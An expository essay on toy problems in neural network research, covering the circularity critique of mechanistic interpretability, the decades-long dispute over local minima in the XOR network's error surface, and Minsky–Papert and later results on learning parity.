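# Toy problems in neural network research: what they show, and how ease of analysis decides which networks get studied

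## Toy problems and the charge of circularity

In neural network research, a toy problem, or toy task, is a small artificial problem with a fully known rule, which researchers study for what it may teach about harder problems. The standard example is the logical function XOR, which takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and gives 1 only when exactly one of them is 1. In other toy tasks, a network must decide whether a string of bits contains an odd number of ones, or add two numbers the way a clock adds hours. Results on such tasks have shaped researchers' beliefs about what neural networks can compute, how training works and what goes on inside a trained network.

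Critics say that much of this research is circular because researchers pick networks they can explain, then present the explanations as knowledge of neural networks in general.

### Networks, training and toy tasks

A neural network is a mathematical function built from many simple units. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the units as analogs of neurons, joined by weights that measure the strength of each connection. Green (2001), in *Scientific Models, Connectionist Networks, and Cognitive Science*, works through a five-unit network that can be calculated by hand. Two input units, A and B, feed two hidden units, C and D (hidden units are those between input and output), which feed one output unit, E. Suppose A is 1 and B is 0. The weights into C are 0.5 and 0.3, so C takes the value 1 × 0.5 + 0 × 0.3 = 0.5. The weights into D are 0.4 and 0.2, so D takes the value 0.4. The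 weights into E are 1.5 and 0.8, so E receives 0.5 × 1.5 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 1.07. This exceeds E's threshold of 1.0, so E switches on.

Green's network computes nothing important, but it is a convenient example of a complete analysis. Substituting the formulas for C and D into the formula for E reduces the network to one expression, 1.07A + 0.61B, and E switches on when the total exceeds 1. Across the four possible inputs, this happens exactly when A is on, so the network copies A regardless of B.

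Larger networks are harder to analyze this way for two reasons. Their hidden units usually pass the sum through a bent or curved function, such as the sigmoid σ(z) = 1/(1 + e<sup>−z</sup>), so the layers can't be reduced to a line of algebra. The number of possible input combinations also doubles with each added on-off input, so forty such inputs allow more than a trillion combinations.

Training sets the weights. It usually begins with random values, runs examples through the network and measures the error, for instance as the average squared difference between the network's output ŷ and the right answer y over M examples:

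L = (1/M) Σ (ŷ<sub>m</sub> − y<sub>m</sub>)²

Backpropagation calculates how the loss L would change if each weight moved slightly, and training then moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers L. The loss surface is a landscape with one dimension for each weight and L as its height, and training moves downhill on it. After training, a researcher can read every weight and still not know why those weights solve the task. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) similarly argues that one could in principle write out a whole language model as a single giant formula, but that the formula would be useless for explaining what the model does in a given context.

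Most current language models are transformers. A transformer takes in a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Through an operation called attention, each position in the sequence takes information from other positions, in amounts that depend on the content. These models have billions of parameters, which are the weights and biases (constants that the units add to their sums). Mechanistic interpretability researchers try to reverse-engineer trained networks into algorithms a person can follow. This is still an unsolved problem for networks with billions of parameters, according to *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026).

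Reverse engineering has gone furthest on toy tasks. Bau Lab's *Mech Interp Puzzles*, a monthly series of challenges, includes a network that counts the distinct symbols in a sequence of ten and another that finds the largest number in a list. *Small Enough to Know Everything* (2026) illustrates the appeal with tasks that have a few hundred possible inputs and transformers with about 10,000 parameters. At that size, a researcher can list every input with its right answer, calculate the best accuracy any model could reach, and finish an experiment of three hundred training runs over lunch. "Toy" describes the task, so a researcher can also give a toy task to a very large network, and some of the more interesting disputes are about such cases.

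### Four kinds of claim

People draw four kinds of conclusion from toy tasks, and each needs its own sort of evidence. XOR can illustrate all of them.

A *possibility claim* is the claim that some network of a given kind can compute or learn a task. For example, a network with two hidden units can compute XOR. One working example proves the claim, even if nobody understands how the example works. A *limit claim* is the claim that networks of a given kind cannot compute or learn a task, or can do so only with very large resources. For example, a network with no hidden units cannot compute XOR. Failed attempts only weakly support a limit claim, because the next attempt might succeed. A limit claim therefore needs a proof that covers every setting of the weights.

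A *mechanism claim* is the claim that a trained network solves its task by a particular internal procedure. For example, one hidden unit might detect "at least one input is on", the other might detect "both are on", and the output might subtract the second from the first. The evidence has to come from inside that network, preferably from changing its parts and observing the effect. Finally, a *forecast claim* is the claim that a result on a toy task predicts what happens in larger networks or on real data. Work on the toy task alone cannot establish a forecast claim, so researchers also have to examine the larger network.

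### The argument and its three versions

The charge of circularity, set out in steps, runs like this:

1. Researchers can completely analyse only small networks on simple tasks.
2. So they analyse small networks on simple tasks.
3. They and their readers count the analyses as knowledge of neural networks.
4. That knowledge guides the choice of the next task, the next network and the next tool.

On their own, these steps are mostly harmless, since every science begins with problems it can handle. The problem is the unqualified phrase "neural networks" in step 3, which turns a claim about the mechanism of one small network into a forecast about all the others. Strictly speaking, this is a selection effect with feedback, because researchers choose networks that are easy to analyze, and that ease makes the success they report more likely. However, "circularity" can refer to three separate complaints,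 and answering one may not answer the others.

The simplest complaint is that researchers select networks that are easy to analyse. Suppose the world contains 1,000 trained networks, of which 40 are simple enough to analyse with existing methods. Researchers analyse those 40 and succeed with 36. The published success rate is 90%, but only 3.6% of all the networks have been explained. A reader who takes the 90% as the chance of explaining a network picked at random from the thousand overestimates that chance by a factor of 25. Whatever made the 36 easy to analyse may also make their internal workings unlike those of the other 964.

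Critics also complain that researchers treat successes as proof that a method works. In the same invented example, suppose somebody builds a better tool, tries it on the same 40 networks and explains 39. The published success rate rises to 97.5%, while the share of all networks explained rises only from 3.6% to 3.9%. The tool is better at explaining those 40 networks, but the test can't show whether it would help with the remaining 960.

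The last complaint is that researchers may redesign the networks themselves, either to make them easier to read or to make them do well on the toy task. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) mentions an example of the first kind, in which researchers swapped in a different activation function so that more units would respond to a single concept each, but made other units harder to interpret. If builders replaced 360 of the 960 intractable networks with tractable ones, the same 90% rate would mean that researchers could explain 360 networks in every 1,000, but they would understand the networks people used to build no better than before. That could still be a good outcome if the new networks do the same work equally well. Researchers can measure whether they do, so this complaint is the easiest to test by ordinary means.

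### Casper's critique

Stephen Casper, then a doctoral student at MIT, made the charge of circularity against mechanistic interpretability in a series of blog posts in 2023. Judging the field by an engineer's standard, Casper argued that interpretability tools should find faults in AI systems that matter, but that the field's best-known papers had explained small tasks instead.

Casper reviewed three examples. One group studied units that detect curves in images and found that the network builds edges from pixels and curves from edges, much as anyone would expect. Others studied induction heads, parts of a transformer that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict the token that followed it. A machine with two states could do the same job. The researchers examined these heads directly only in small models, and relied mostly on correlation and analogy for large ones. Another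 paper explained how a small transformer does modular addition.

Studying a larger network does not by itself solve the problem, because the task can still be a toy. For example, researchers had asked how GPT-2 small, a real language model from OpenAI, completes sentences such as one in which Mary and John visit a shop, John hands over some milk, and the model has to supply the recipient's name. They proposed that the model collects the names, strikes out any that occur twice and outputs the one left over. Casper offered a different sentence, in which Alice reminds Bob that it is Charlie's birthday and that Charlie wants roller skates, so Bob gives a pair to someone. The proposed mechanism would output Alice, the only name that occurs once, but GPT-2 small correctly outputs Charlie. The researchers had explained what the model does on a restricted set of sentences, but not how it handles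 others.

Casper objected that these papers did not explain how the tasks were chosen or argue that the tasks were relevant to safety. Readers could not tell how many tasks a team had tried, because a team that tried ten and wrote up the one that worked would produce the same paper as a team that tried only one. Casper therefore suspected that some of the results came from what was in effect p-hacking, which means running many analyses and reporting the one that comes out well.

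The other objection is that the tasks had trivial solutions. Casper argued that the hard part of reverse engineering is coming up with a hypothesis about the mechanism. This takes almost no effort when a person could write a short program for the task. But people use neural networks for tasks they cannot write a program for, so toy tasks do not test the step that will be hardest in practice. Casper expected dangerous failures of advanced systems to come from mechanisms nobody would guess, and concluded that the field should put its effort into automating the search for hypotheses.

 

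Undisclosed selection is the more serious objection, because readers cannot correct for it. The objection about trivial solutions goes a little too far. Someone can know a short program for a task without knowing which program the network has learned, and the network trained on modular addition used a method few people would have written down. Casper also granted that the work on curves and on modular addition was thorough enough to leave little room for doubt. The critique therefore damages the forecast claims but not the mechanism claims.

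A year later, Bereska and Gavves made the same complaint under the name *streetlight interpretability*, a term they credit to Casper. The name alludes to the old joke about a man who looks for his lost keys under the lamp because the light is better there. They define it as examining AI systems only under ideal conditions of maximal interpretability, and they connect it with cherry-picking, where a few convincing examples stand in for a full evaluation. They worry that researchers will miss phenomena that appear only in realistic and varied settings. Yet they also recommend testing new tools on toy networks with known mechanisms. The two positions are compatible, because failure on a toy network is reason to distrust a tool elsewhere, but success only justifies testing it on harder cases.

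### An older version of the worry

Psychologists had much the same argument three decades earlier, over networks as models of the human mind. In *Networks and Theories* (1991), Michael McCloskey argued that such networks are neither theories nor simulations of theories, though they may help people develop theories if researchers first understand how the networks work. For example, a network that makes the same reading mistakes as people supports a theory of reading only if the features that the theory describes produce the mistakes. The mistakes might instead come from the learning rule, the number of hidden units or the way the researcher scored the answers, and researchers cannot tell which without understanding the network.

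Coltheart's *Connectionist Modelling and Cognitive Psychology* describes a network for reading aloud that had 100 hidden units, a number its designers had chosen arbitrarily, and a vocabulary of about 3,000 words, some 700 of them with irregular spellings. The designers looked for hidden units devoted to the irregular words and found none. But there were seven times as many irregular words as hidden units, so the result might have reflected only their choice of 100 and nothing about reading. Coltheart therefore gave up on trained networks and kept only hard-wired ones, whose workings the psychologist decides in advance, openly selecting networks for ease of analysis.

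McCloskey thought networks could be useful in the way laboratory animals are, because researchers can do things to a network that they could never do to a person, and they know its structure exactly. Green objected that results carry over from rats to humans because the two share a physiology and an evolutionary history, whereas nothing comparable links a network to a mind. This objection is weaker when a small transformer stands in for a large one, since both have the same kinds of parts and learn by the same procedure. But how similar the two must be for a result to carry over is an empirical question, and the answer may differ from one finding to the next.

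*The Importance of Understanding Deep Learning* sets out the philosopher Emily Sullivan's view that some black boxes are harmless, so a network need not be transparent to be useful. If a climate model has to compute factorials, a scientist can learn about the climate from it without knowing which factorial routine it runs. This argument helps little when the network is itself the thing one wants to understand, rather than a tool for studying something else.

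### The case for simple models

In *The Place of Modeling in Cognitive Science*, McClelland (2009) responded to the complaint that models are opaque by proposing that researchers study the models themselves, using more mathematics, even when the mathematics requires heavy simplification. He borrowed a parable from Borges about mapmakers who pursue realism until their maps are as large as the territory, and useless. A model that kept every detail would be no easier to understand than the original.

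McClelland acknowledged the drawbacks of simplifying his models. One early model treated mental processing as a chain of stages, each passing on its results gradually. Its simplifications let him show that a pattern in reaction times could arise without discrete stages, though psychologists had taken the pattern as proof of them. Later work found that the model got other properties of reaction times wrong, and McClelland suspected that he had oversimplified the sources of variability. He also insisted that a good fit shows only that the data have not ruled a model out, not that the model is correct. He advised following the simplified analysis with simulations that drop the simplifications, which amounts to testing the forecast claim.

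The reading networks show what a simple model can do even when nobody fully understands it. Coltheart had held that no single procedure could read both irregular words such as "pint" and invented ones such as "zint". An early network seemed to support him, since its pronunciations of a set of invented words followed the usual rules only about 60% of the time. McClelland and his colleagues then changed how the network coded letters and sounds, and a very similar network read both kinds of word about as well as people do. That one working example was enough to refute Coltheart's claim. McCloskey's condition applies to claims about mechanism, but a claim about what is possible need not meet it.

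Casper, too, defended toy models up to a point. Casper wrote in the posts that researchers need exploratory work, and in an interview with Daniel Filan, who hosts a podcast on AI safety, asked for a mix of basic science and engineering. Casper objected to basic work making up most of the research, partly because applications show more clearly whether a field is making progress. One reader of the posts replied that toy problems have very often led to scientific theories that helped with real problems. Casper agreed, but answered that the toy problems in this field might be of an easier kind than the real ones, and that six years of such work had shown no clear trend toward competitive tools. The reader's point is fair, but it is subject to selection bias, since people remember the toy problems that led to something useful.

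Some later evidence favours the defenders. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Potts (2025) credits the discovery of induction heads with leading to better designs for a family of language models. However, he cannot point to a comparable success in safety, and he urges his colleagues to choose problems that matter over toy problems that only illustrate a method. Neel Nanda, who led the modular addition study, has since turned his team toward testable tasks on current models, as he explains in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*.

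Others have kept studying tiny networks and have started to publish their failures. In January 2026 the Alignment Research Center, which researches the theory of AI safety, released *AlgZoo*, a collection of networks with between 8 and 1,408 parameters. The largest one the group believed it more or less fully understood had 32 parameters. It had put substantial effort into understanding one with 432 and failed. Reporting this gives some of the missing information about how many attempts fail. It also undermines the first step of the circularity argument, because it shows that researchers can fail to fully analyse even very small networks on simple tasks. The group defends the work in *AlgZoo* by arguing that anyone who hopes to understand a model with billions of parameters probably has to be able to understand one with a few hundred easily.

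Yang, Arora and Bachmann (2025), physicists at the University of Georgia, state plainly in *Dissecting a Small Artificial Neural Network* why people choose toy problems. They observe that nobody can follow a modern network's learning process in full detail, so they study one of the smallest networks that can do anything meaningful. Theirs computes XOR with two hidden units and nine parameters, few enough for them to map cross-sections of its loss surface and repeat their measurements as often as they like. They expect general insights from it because, they say, large networks learn in a similar way. Both do use backpropagation, but the claim that learning also proceeds similarly in both is a prediction, and the largest network they used for comparison had 18 hidden units and 73 parameters.

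## XOR: four data points and a long dispute about the error surface

XOR has two inputs, so four lines describe it completely:

| x₁ | x₂ | XOR |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

Suppose a single unit with weights w₁ and w₂, which switches on when its weighted sum reaches a threshold t, could compute XOR. Each line of the table would then impose a condition:

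- 0, 0 must give 0, so 0 < t
- 0, 1 must give 1, so w₂ ≥ t
- 1, 0 must give 1, so w₁ ≥ t
- 1, 1 must give 0, so w₁ + w₂ < t

Adding the first and last conditions gives w₁ + w₂ < 2t. Adding the middle two gives w₁ + w₂ ≥ 2t. No numbers satisfy both, so no single unit computes XOR. On a graph with one axis for each input, the two points with output 1 are at opposite corners of a square, and no straight line separates them from the two points with output 0. Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert made this limit famous in their 1969 book *Perceptrons*. Of the sixteen possible functions of two on-off inputs, a single unit can compute all except XOR and its opposite.

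### A solution set by hand

Two hidden units are enough to compute XOR. *Learning XOR*, a technical report from the University of Stirling (Bland, 1998), gives a set of weights that works. One hidden unit computes NAND ("not both"), with weights −1 and −1 and threshold −1.5. The other computes OR, with weights 1 and 1 and threshold 0.5. The output unit computes the AND of their results, with weights 1 and 1 and threshold 1.5.

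| Inputs | NAND unit: sum → result | OR unit: sum → result | Output unit: sum → result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 → 1 | 0 → 0 | 1 → 0 |
| 0, 1 | −1 → 1 | 1 → 1 | 2 → 1 |
| 1, 0 | −1 → 1 | 1 → 1 | 2 → 1 |
| 1, 1 | −2 → 0 | 2 → 1 | 1 → 0 |

Backpropagation cannot train this network as it stands, because a unit that jumps from 0 to 1 gives no information about the effect of a small change in a weight. Trained networks therefore use a smooth function such as the sigmoid. When Bland put sigmoids into the hand-set network and kept the weights, the network stopped working. It produced 0.4244 where the answer should be 0 and 0.4366 where it should be 1. The four squared errors add up to 0.9951, barely below the total of 1 for a network that always outputs 0.5.

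Multiplying all the weights and thresholds by 100 fixes the network, because large sums push a sigmoid very close to 0 or 1. But a sigmoid never reaches either value exactly while the weights are finite. If the targets are 0 and 1, a network that has found the solution can always reduce its error slightly by making its weights larger, and the error approaches zero only as the weights grow without limit. This matters a good deal for the dispute about training.

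Solutions are also rare. Each of the three units can compute 14 functions, which makes 14³ = 2,744 combinations. Bland found that only 16 of them produce XOR. With all its weights picked at random from a range centred on zero, a network of threshold units would compute XOR about once in 1,300 tries.

### A standard test of training methods

XOR was a convenient test because it was the simplest task that needed a hidden layer, and a computer could run it in moments. In *XOR*, a benchmark description from Carnegie Mellon University, Fahlman wrote that the task had become the most popular benchmark for learning methods, and described two common layouts. The first is the one above, with two hidden units and nine weights, counting the three thresholds or biases. The second has only one hidden unit, but the inputs also connect directly to the output, which makes seven weights.

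A run succeeds when the network gets all four cases right. Researchers disagreed about how close to 0 or 1 an output had to be, so Fahlman proposed that everyone count outputs in the lowest 40% of the range as 0, those in the highest 40% as 1, and those in the middle 20% as wrong. He also proposed restarting runs that take too long, with new random weights, and including the lost time in the average.

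Published training times vary enormously, measured in epochs, or passes through all four cases. For the nine-weight network, Robert Jacobs reported an average of 538.9 epochs with ordinary backpropagation, and Fahlman reported 24.22 with a faster method called quickprop. For the seven-weight network, the averages ranged from 9.11 epochs with quickprop to 3,063 with ordinary backpropagation. These figures depend heavily on the method, the step size and the starting weights, and are of little use for understanding XOR itself.

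They also depend on how researchers treated failed runs. Jacobs threw out one run in 25 because it never converged. Fahlman restarted 14 runs in 100 and counted the wasted time. An average that leaves out failed runs makes training look more dependable than it was, and researchers would soon argue over the failures.

### Reports of traps

Since training only moves downhill on the loss surface, it might end in a local minimum, a point at least as low as those around it but higher than some point elsewhere. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986), in *Learning Internal Representations by Error Propagation*, which did much to popularise backpropagation, trained networks on XOR hundreds of times. Two runs failed, both with the nine-weight network. In each, the network answered two cases correctly and gave 0.5 for the other two. After 6,587 presentations of each case, more training made the weights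 larger but did not improve the answers. They called this a local minimum and judged such cases to be quite rare.

Other researchers reported more local minima. According to Bland's review, Hirose and colleagues found in 1991 that every run failed if the starting weights were within 0.05 of zero, and they attributed the failures to a local minimum there. In the same year, Lisboa and Perantonis published what they presented as a complete mathematical solution of the problem, with five examples of local minima.

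The first firm result in the other direction concerned the seven-weight network. In *Classification of all Stationary Points on a Neural Network Error Surface*, Sprinkhuizen-Kuyper and Boers sketched a proof that this network has no local minima apart from its solutions, and they published the full version in 1996. They showed that every stationary point (a point where the surface is level in every direction) with a nonzero error is a saddle point, where some directions lead up and others lead down. The saddle points take up no volume in the seven-dimensional weight space, so a run has no chance of starting on one by accident. Their targets were 0.1 and 0.9, which a sigmoid can reach, so the perfect solutions lie at finite weights.

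They also showed how easily a saddle point can be mistaken for a minimum. One of their saddle points looks like a minimum when the error is graphed against each weight separately, but changing several weights together in the right proportions lowers the error. The function a² + b² − 3ab behaves the same way at the point where a and b are both 0. Changing only a, or only b, raises its value, but increasing both by the same amount lowers it, because a² + a² − 3a² = −a².

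### Nine weights and sixteen solutions

The question was not settled for the nine-weight network until June 1998, when Bland's report and Hamey's *XOR has no local minima* both appeared. Hamey (1998) looked for routes by which a training run could leave any supposed local minimum, and proved that the error surface has none. Bland reached a similar conclusion largely by computation, and stated that the surface has exactly sixteen minima, all of them solutions, one for each workable combination of threshold units. Bland added that many earlier authors had been wrong.

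Bland took one starting point for each of the 2,744 combinations and ran backpropagation from it. In 85% of cases it failed to find a solution in a practical number of steps. A search program then looked for a path from where each run had stopped to a solution, along which the error never rose, and found one every time. The program also found such paths for all five of Lisboa and Perantonis's examples. The first had failed in the same way as the network from 1986, with two right answers and two outputs of about one half. Backpropagation made almost no progress on it in 100,000 steps, yet downhill paths led from there to two different solutions.

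This is strong evidence but not a proof, because the program moved in small steps and could have stepped over a thin ridge. Bland acknowledged this and used steps small enough to make it unlikely. The proofs by Hamey and by the Leiden researchers are stronger evidence.

In *The local minima of the error surface of the 2-2-1 XOR network* (1999), Sprinkhuizen-Kuyper and Boers explained why so many people had seen traps. The nine-weight surface does have regions of local minima with nonzero error, but only where a hidden unit is saturated, meaning that its output is exactly 0 or 1, which a sigmoid reaches only at infinite weights. From every finite point, a path leads steadily down to zero error. Bland's count of sixteen therefore needs qualifying, since Bland tested only finite points. In *Local Minima and Plateaus in Hierarchical Structures of Multilayer Perceptrons* (1999), Fukumizu and Amari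 likewise summarized the dispute by saying that the supposed local minima correspond to minima with infinite weights.

Rounding in computer arithmetic blurs this distinction. In 32-bit arithmetic, a sigmoid rounds to exactly 1 once its input passes about 17, and in 64-bit arithmetic, about 37. Beyond that point the computed surface is flat, though the true surface still slopes. This fits the observation by Sprinkhuizen-Kuyper and Boers that experiments with higher numerical precision find fewer "local minima".

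### Why training stalls anyway

Even when a downhill path to a solution exists, backpropagation may not find it in a reasonable time, because it always takes the steepest direction. Bland described two places where this causes problems. One is a plateau, where the error surface is nearly level and the steepest direction is outward, toward larger weights. Moving that way lowers the error by less and less. The route to a solution starts out almost sideways, and often some weights must move away from their final values before they come back. The other is a trench with steep walls and a nearly level floor, where runs get trapped and drift outward without end. The growing weights that Rumelhart and colleagues noticed in 1986 were a sign of this drift.

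Saddle points slow training as well, because the ground around them is nearly level. They seem to be plentiful: Coetzee and Stonick (1996), in *488 Solutions to the XOR Problem*, used a method that finds stationary points one after another, and found far more saddles than local minima. (The "solutions" of the title are stationary points, and most of them do not compute XOR.)

Whether a network escapes a saddle can also depend on how often its weights are updated. Sprinkhuizen-Kuyper and Boers started the seven-weight network exactly on the saddle where all weights are zero. It stayed there when they updated the weights only after all four cases, because the four corrections cancelled out, but it escaped and found a solution when they updated after each case.

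Fukumizu and Arami proved a more general result about plateaus. If a hidden unit in a trained network has an outgoing weight of 2, it can be replaced with two units that have the same incoming weights as the original and outgoing weights that add up to 2, such as 0.5 and 1.5. The network's output does not change, so a stationary point of the smaller network becomes a whole line of stationary points in the larger one. Under some conditions, part of this line consists of local minima and the rest of saddles. Training can then wander along the flat part for a long time before it reaches a point where the error can decrease. This is the most useful result in this literature for larger networks. It applies to any target function and to networks with one hidden layer of any size, so it does not depend on extrapolating from XOR.

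### More hidden units and a penalty on large weights

Twenty years later, *The Loss Surface of XOR Artificial Neural Networks* (Mehta, Zhao and colleagues, 2018) seemed to show that the XOR error surface has local minima after all. The researchers tried to list every minimum, using programs that chemists use to map the energy of molecules. They had considered real data, including the MNIST collection of handwritten digits, but a network that handles MNIST well has too many weights for an exhaustive search. They chose XOR because it is not trivial, they already knew what size of network solves it, and that network has few weights. This is selection for ease of analysis, as in the circularity argument, though here the researchers disclosed it.

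Their networks had one to six hidden units. They added a penalty to the usual error, equal to λ times the sum of the squared weights. This common technique, called regularisation, discourages large weights. The number of minima grew rapidly with the number of hidden units and fell as λ increased. With six hidden units and λ = 0.01, only two minima remained besides the one where every weight is zero.

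This does not contradict the proofs of the 1990s, because the penalty changes the surface. Without the penalty, the weights can keep growing forever along a gentle downward slope, but the penalty raises the loss for large weights, so the slope ends in a minimum at some finite distance. Bland found downhill routes to all sixteen solutions from the point where all weights are zero, while Mehta and colleagues found that the same point is a minimum at every setting they tried. The original surface is so flat there that even a tiny penalty, which rises in every direction from zero, turns the point into a minimum. Mehta and colleagues also warned that earlier work had often used different loss functions, so the surfaces may not be directly comparable.

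Having more minima did not make their networks worse. With the weakest penalty, λ = 0.000001, and at least three hidden units, every minimum they found fitted all four data points, again apart from the one at zero. The networks with one or two hidden units had minima that failed to fit the data. However, Sprinkhuizen-Kuyper and Boers (1999), in *A local minimum for the 2-3-1 XOR network*, found a region of local minima with nonzero error in a network with three hidden units. Researchers had believed that a theorem ruled this out, but its proof holds only under an unusual definition of a local minimum.

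Mehta and colleagues also found that the solution with two hidden units is no longer a minimum when the network has more than two. If the extra units have zero weights, the network still computes XOR, but it is at a saddle point, and moving downhill from there brings more units into use. The minima they found in the larger networks used at least three hidden units. Even someone who fully understands the two-unit solution therefore can't assume that a slightly larger network will learn the same thing.

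### The nine-weight network in 2025

The physicists Yang and colleagues returned to the nine-weight network with far more computing power. They started all the weights between 0 and 0.1 and used a learning rate, or step size, of 0.1. For tens of thousands of epochs the average loss stayed around 0.25, the loss of a network that outputs 0.5 for every input. After about 70,000 epochs it dropped suddenly. Until then the two hidden units had given nearly the same output, and the loss fell when their outputs diverged. This fits Fukumizu and Amari's account, since two units that behave identically are equivalent to one, and one is not enough for XOR in this layout.

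Yang and colleagues needed nearly three thousand times as many epochs as Fahlman, whose runs took about two dozen on a network of the same shape. Much of the difference is probably because they started so close to the flat region around zero and used a plain training method with a small step. The network converged much faster when they switched to Adam, which adjusts the step size for each weight.

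After the drop, the loss fell roughly as 1/τ, where τ is the number of epochs, so cutting it to a tenth took about ten times as many epochs. The weights kept drifting for as long as training continued. The researchers had not expected this, but it follows from using targets of 0 and 1, which a sigmoid can approach but never reach.

Yang and colleagues also reported local minima. To picture the surface, they held seven weights at the values of one solution and varied the other two, for all 36 possible pairs. On some of these slices, a run got stuck at a high loss and stayed there for millions of epochs. Because the run could change only two weights, it cannot show whether changing the other seven would have lowered the loss, and the proofs from the 1990s establish that some downhill route always exists. They left how the slices fit together to future work.

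Their other main result concerns larger networks. They estimated how much of the weight space lies at each level of loss. With two hidden units, most of it lies near a few loss values, such as 0.25 and 0.5, with very little in between, so a training run has to cross from one level to the next. As they added hidden units, the smaller peaks in this distribution disappeared, which they took as support for earlier claims that large networks meet almost no barriers in training. For XOR, though, the gain was modest. A network with 18 hidden units got through the early plateau no faster than the small one and pulled ahead only in the final phase, where its loss fell as about 1/τ<sup>1.2</sup>.

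### The smallest network is an odd one

From 1986 to 1998, published work described local minima in a nine-weight network that proofs later showed to have none at finite weights. The mistake persists in cybertronai's *XOR*, a recent online rerun of the 1986 experiments. In the rerun, 25 of 30 runs with the nine-weight network succeeded within 5,000 epochs. The write-up attributes the five failures to local minima, but a limit of 5,000 epochs is not enough to distinguish a local minimum from a long plateau. The write-up also credits the nine-weight network with a solution that Rumelhart and colleagues obtained with the seven-weight network after 558 passes through the data.

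Experts misread a surface with nine dimensions for a long time, so claims about surfaces with billions deserve some suspicion, especially when they rest on stalled training runs or two-dimensional pictures. The problem's small size eventually helped, because it allowed proofs that cover every setting of the weights.

The smallest XOR network is a poor guide to how larger networks train. Rumelhart and colleagues reported that networks with two hidden units needed about 245 presentations of each case on average, while those with 32 needed about 120. All 100 of Fahlman's runs with four hidden units succeeded, in 5.6 epochs on average, though he had also widened the range of starting weights. A researcher who picks the smallest network because it is the easiest to analyse gets one that is unusually hard to train, and a forecast for larger networks based on its failures would be too pessimistic.

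XOR cannot test generalisation, the ability to handle cases that were not in the training data, because the training set contains all four possible inputs. If a researcher holds one back, the other three do not determine its answer. Without the input 1, 1, for example, the remaining data fit OR as well as XOR. Sprinkhuizen-Kuyper and Boers estimated that random weights produce XOR so rarely, compared with the other functions, that a network trained on fewer than four cases would almost always learn something else. Parity, which extends XOR to longer strings of bits, has enough cases for researchers to hold some back for testing.

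## Parity: what a hard toy task says about scale

The parity of n inputs is 1 if an odd number of them are on and 0 otherwise, so 10110 gives 1 and 10010 gives 0. XOR is the case with two inputs. Researchers can increase n and measure how much harder the task becomes to learn. In the 1980s, critics of neural networks used this growth in difficulty to argue that success on small problems would not carry over to large ones.

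### The 1969 theorem

In *Perceptrons*, Minsky and Papert (1969) analysed machines with two stages. In the first stage, each of several fixed partial units computes a 0 or 1 from some of the inputs. In the second, a single output unit adds up these results, using adjustable weights, and switches on if the total exceeds a threshold. The order of a machine is the largest number of inputs that any of its partial units depends on. The order of a task is the lowest order of any machine that computes it.

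Minsky and Papert proved that parity on n inputs has order n. This means that a machine cannot compute parity unless at least one of its partial units depends on all n inputs, no matter how many partial units it has or what its weights are.

The proof begins by rewriting each partial unit as a weighted sum of products of inputs. XOR, for example, equals x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂. For a unit that depends on k inputs, the sum contains only products of at most k inputs, so it is enough to consider machines whose partial units are products.

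The next step uses symmetry. Shuffling the inputs never changes their parity. So take a machine that computes parity, make a copy for every way of shuffling the inputs, and average the weights of the copies. Every copy has a total above the threshold for odd cases and at or below it for even ones, so the average does too. In the averaged machine, all products of i inputs have the same weight, bᵢ. When t inputs are on, the total is

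f(t) = b₀ + b₁t + b₂t(t − 1)/2 + … + b<sub>k</sub>C(t, k)

where C(t, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from t. This is a polynomial in t of degree at most k. But it has to be low at t = 0, high at 1, low at 2 and so on up to n, which means that it crosses the threshold n times. A polynomial of degree k can cross a given level at most k times, so k must be at least n.

The size of the weights is also a problem. For three inputs, one solution adds the inputs, subtracts twice the product of each pair, and adds four times the product of all three. The largest weight doubles with each added input. Minsky and Papert proved that the weights of any averaged machine with a margin of 1 between odd and even cases must grow at least this fast, so at twenty inputs its largest weight is at least 524,288.

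The theorem covers only machines whose partial units each depend on some but not all of the inputs, so it does not rule out computing parity with n hidden units that are each connected to every input. In one such network, the first hidden unit switches on when at least one input is on, the second when at least two are on, and so on. The output unit adds the first, subtracts the second, adds the third and continues alternating. With three inputs on, the total is 1 − 1 + 1 = 1. With four on, it is 0.

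The theorem also didn't settle whether such networks could be trained. Minsky and Papert doubted they could, but called this an intuitive judgement and invited others to confirm or reject it. According to *Minsky and Papert's Analysis*, a set of university course notes, funding agencies and other researchers missed the distinction and heard only that perceptrons don't work.

### Training time from two to eight inputs

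Once backpropagation could train hidden units, researchers wanted to know how long training would take. Tesauro and Janssens (1988), in *Scaling Relationships in Back-propagation Learning*, tested this on parity because it has a simple definition, a symmetrical structure, a known solution and the highest possible order. They expected parity to represent the hardest functions a network might have to learn.

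Their networks had n inputs, one output and 2n hidden units, twice as many as parity requires, to reduce the risk of local minima. Training ran through all 2<sup>n</sup> cases in turn until every output was within 0.1 of the right answer. To compare sizes fairly, they searched for the best learning rate, momentum (how much of the previous weight change carries over into the next) and range of starting weights for each n up to 5, with 10,000 runs per combination. For larger networks they could manage only a few hundred runs, and for seven and eight inputs they did not tune the settings. The study took several weeks of computing on a Sun workstation.

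Fahlman later put their results into *Parity*, a companion to his XOR benchmark, and added his own for quickprop, the faster training method.

| Inputs | Backpropagation: cases presented | Backpropagation: passes through the table | Quickprop: passes through the table |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 95 | 24 | 5.65 |
| 3 | 265 | 33 | 7.43 |
| 4 | 1,200 | 75 | 15.26 |
| 5 | 4,100 | 128 | 22.16 |
| 6 | 20,000 | 312 | 55.96 |
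| 7 | 100,000 | 781 | 72.84 |
| 8 | 500,000 | 1,953 | 172.24 |

Dividing the number of presentations by 4<sup>n</sup> gives values between 4.0 and 7.6, so training time grew roughly as 4<sup>n</sup>. If that continued, thirty inputs would take about 5 × 10<sup>18</sup> presentations, or more than 100,000 years at a million per second. Tesauro and Janssens called the evidence suggestive but by no means conclusive, and thought their last two figures were accurate only to within 50%.

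Part of this growth comes from the design of the experiment. The network had to get every line of the table right, and showing it each line once takes 2<sup>n</sup> presentations. The number of passes through the table grew only as about 2<sup>n</sup>. The experiment also left no cases for testing, so, like the XOR runs, it could not measure generalisation.

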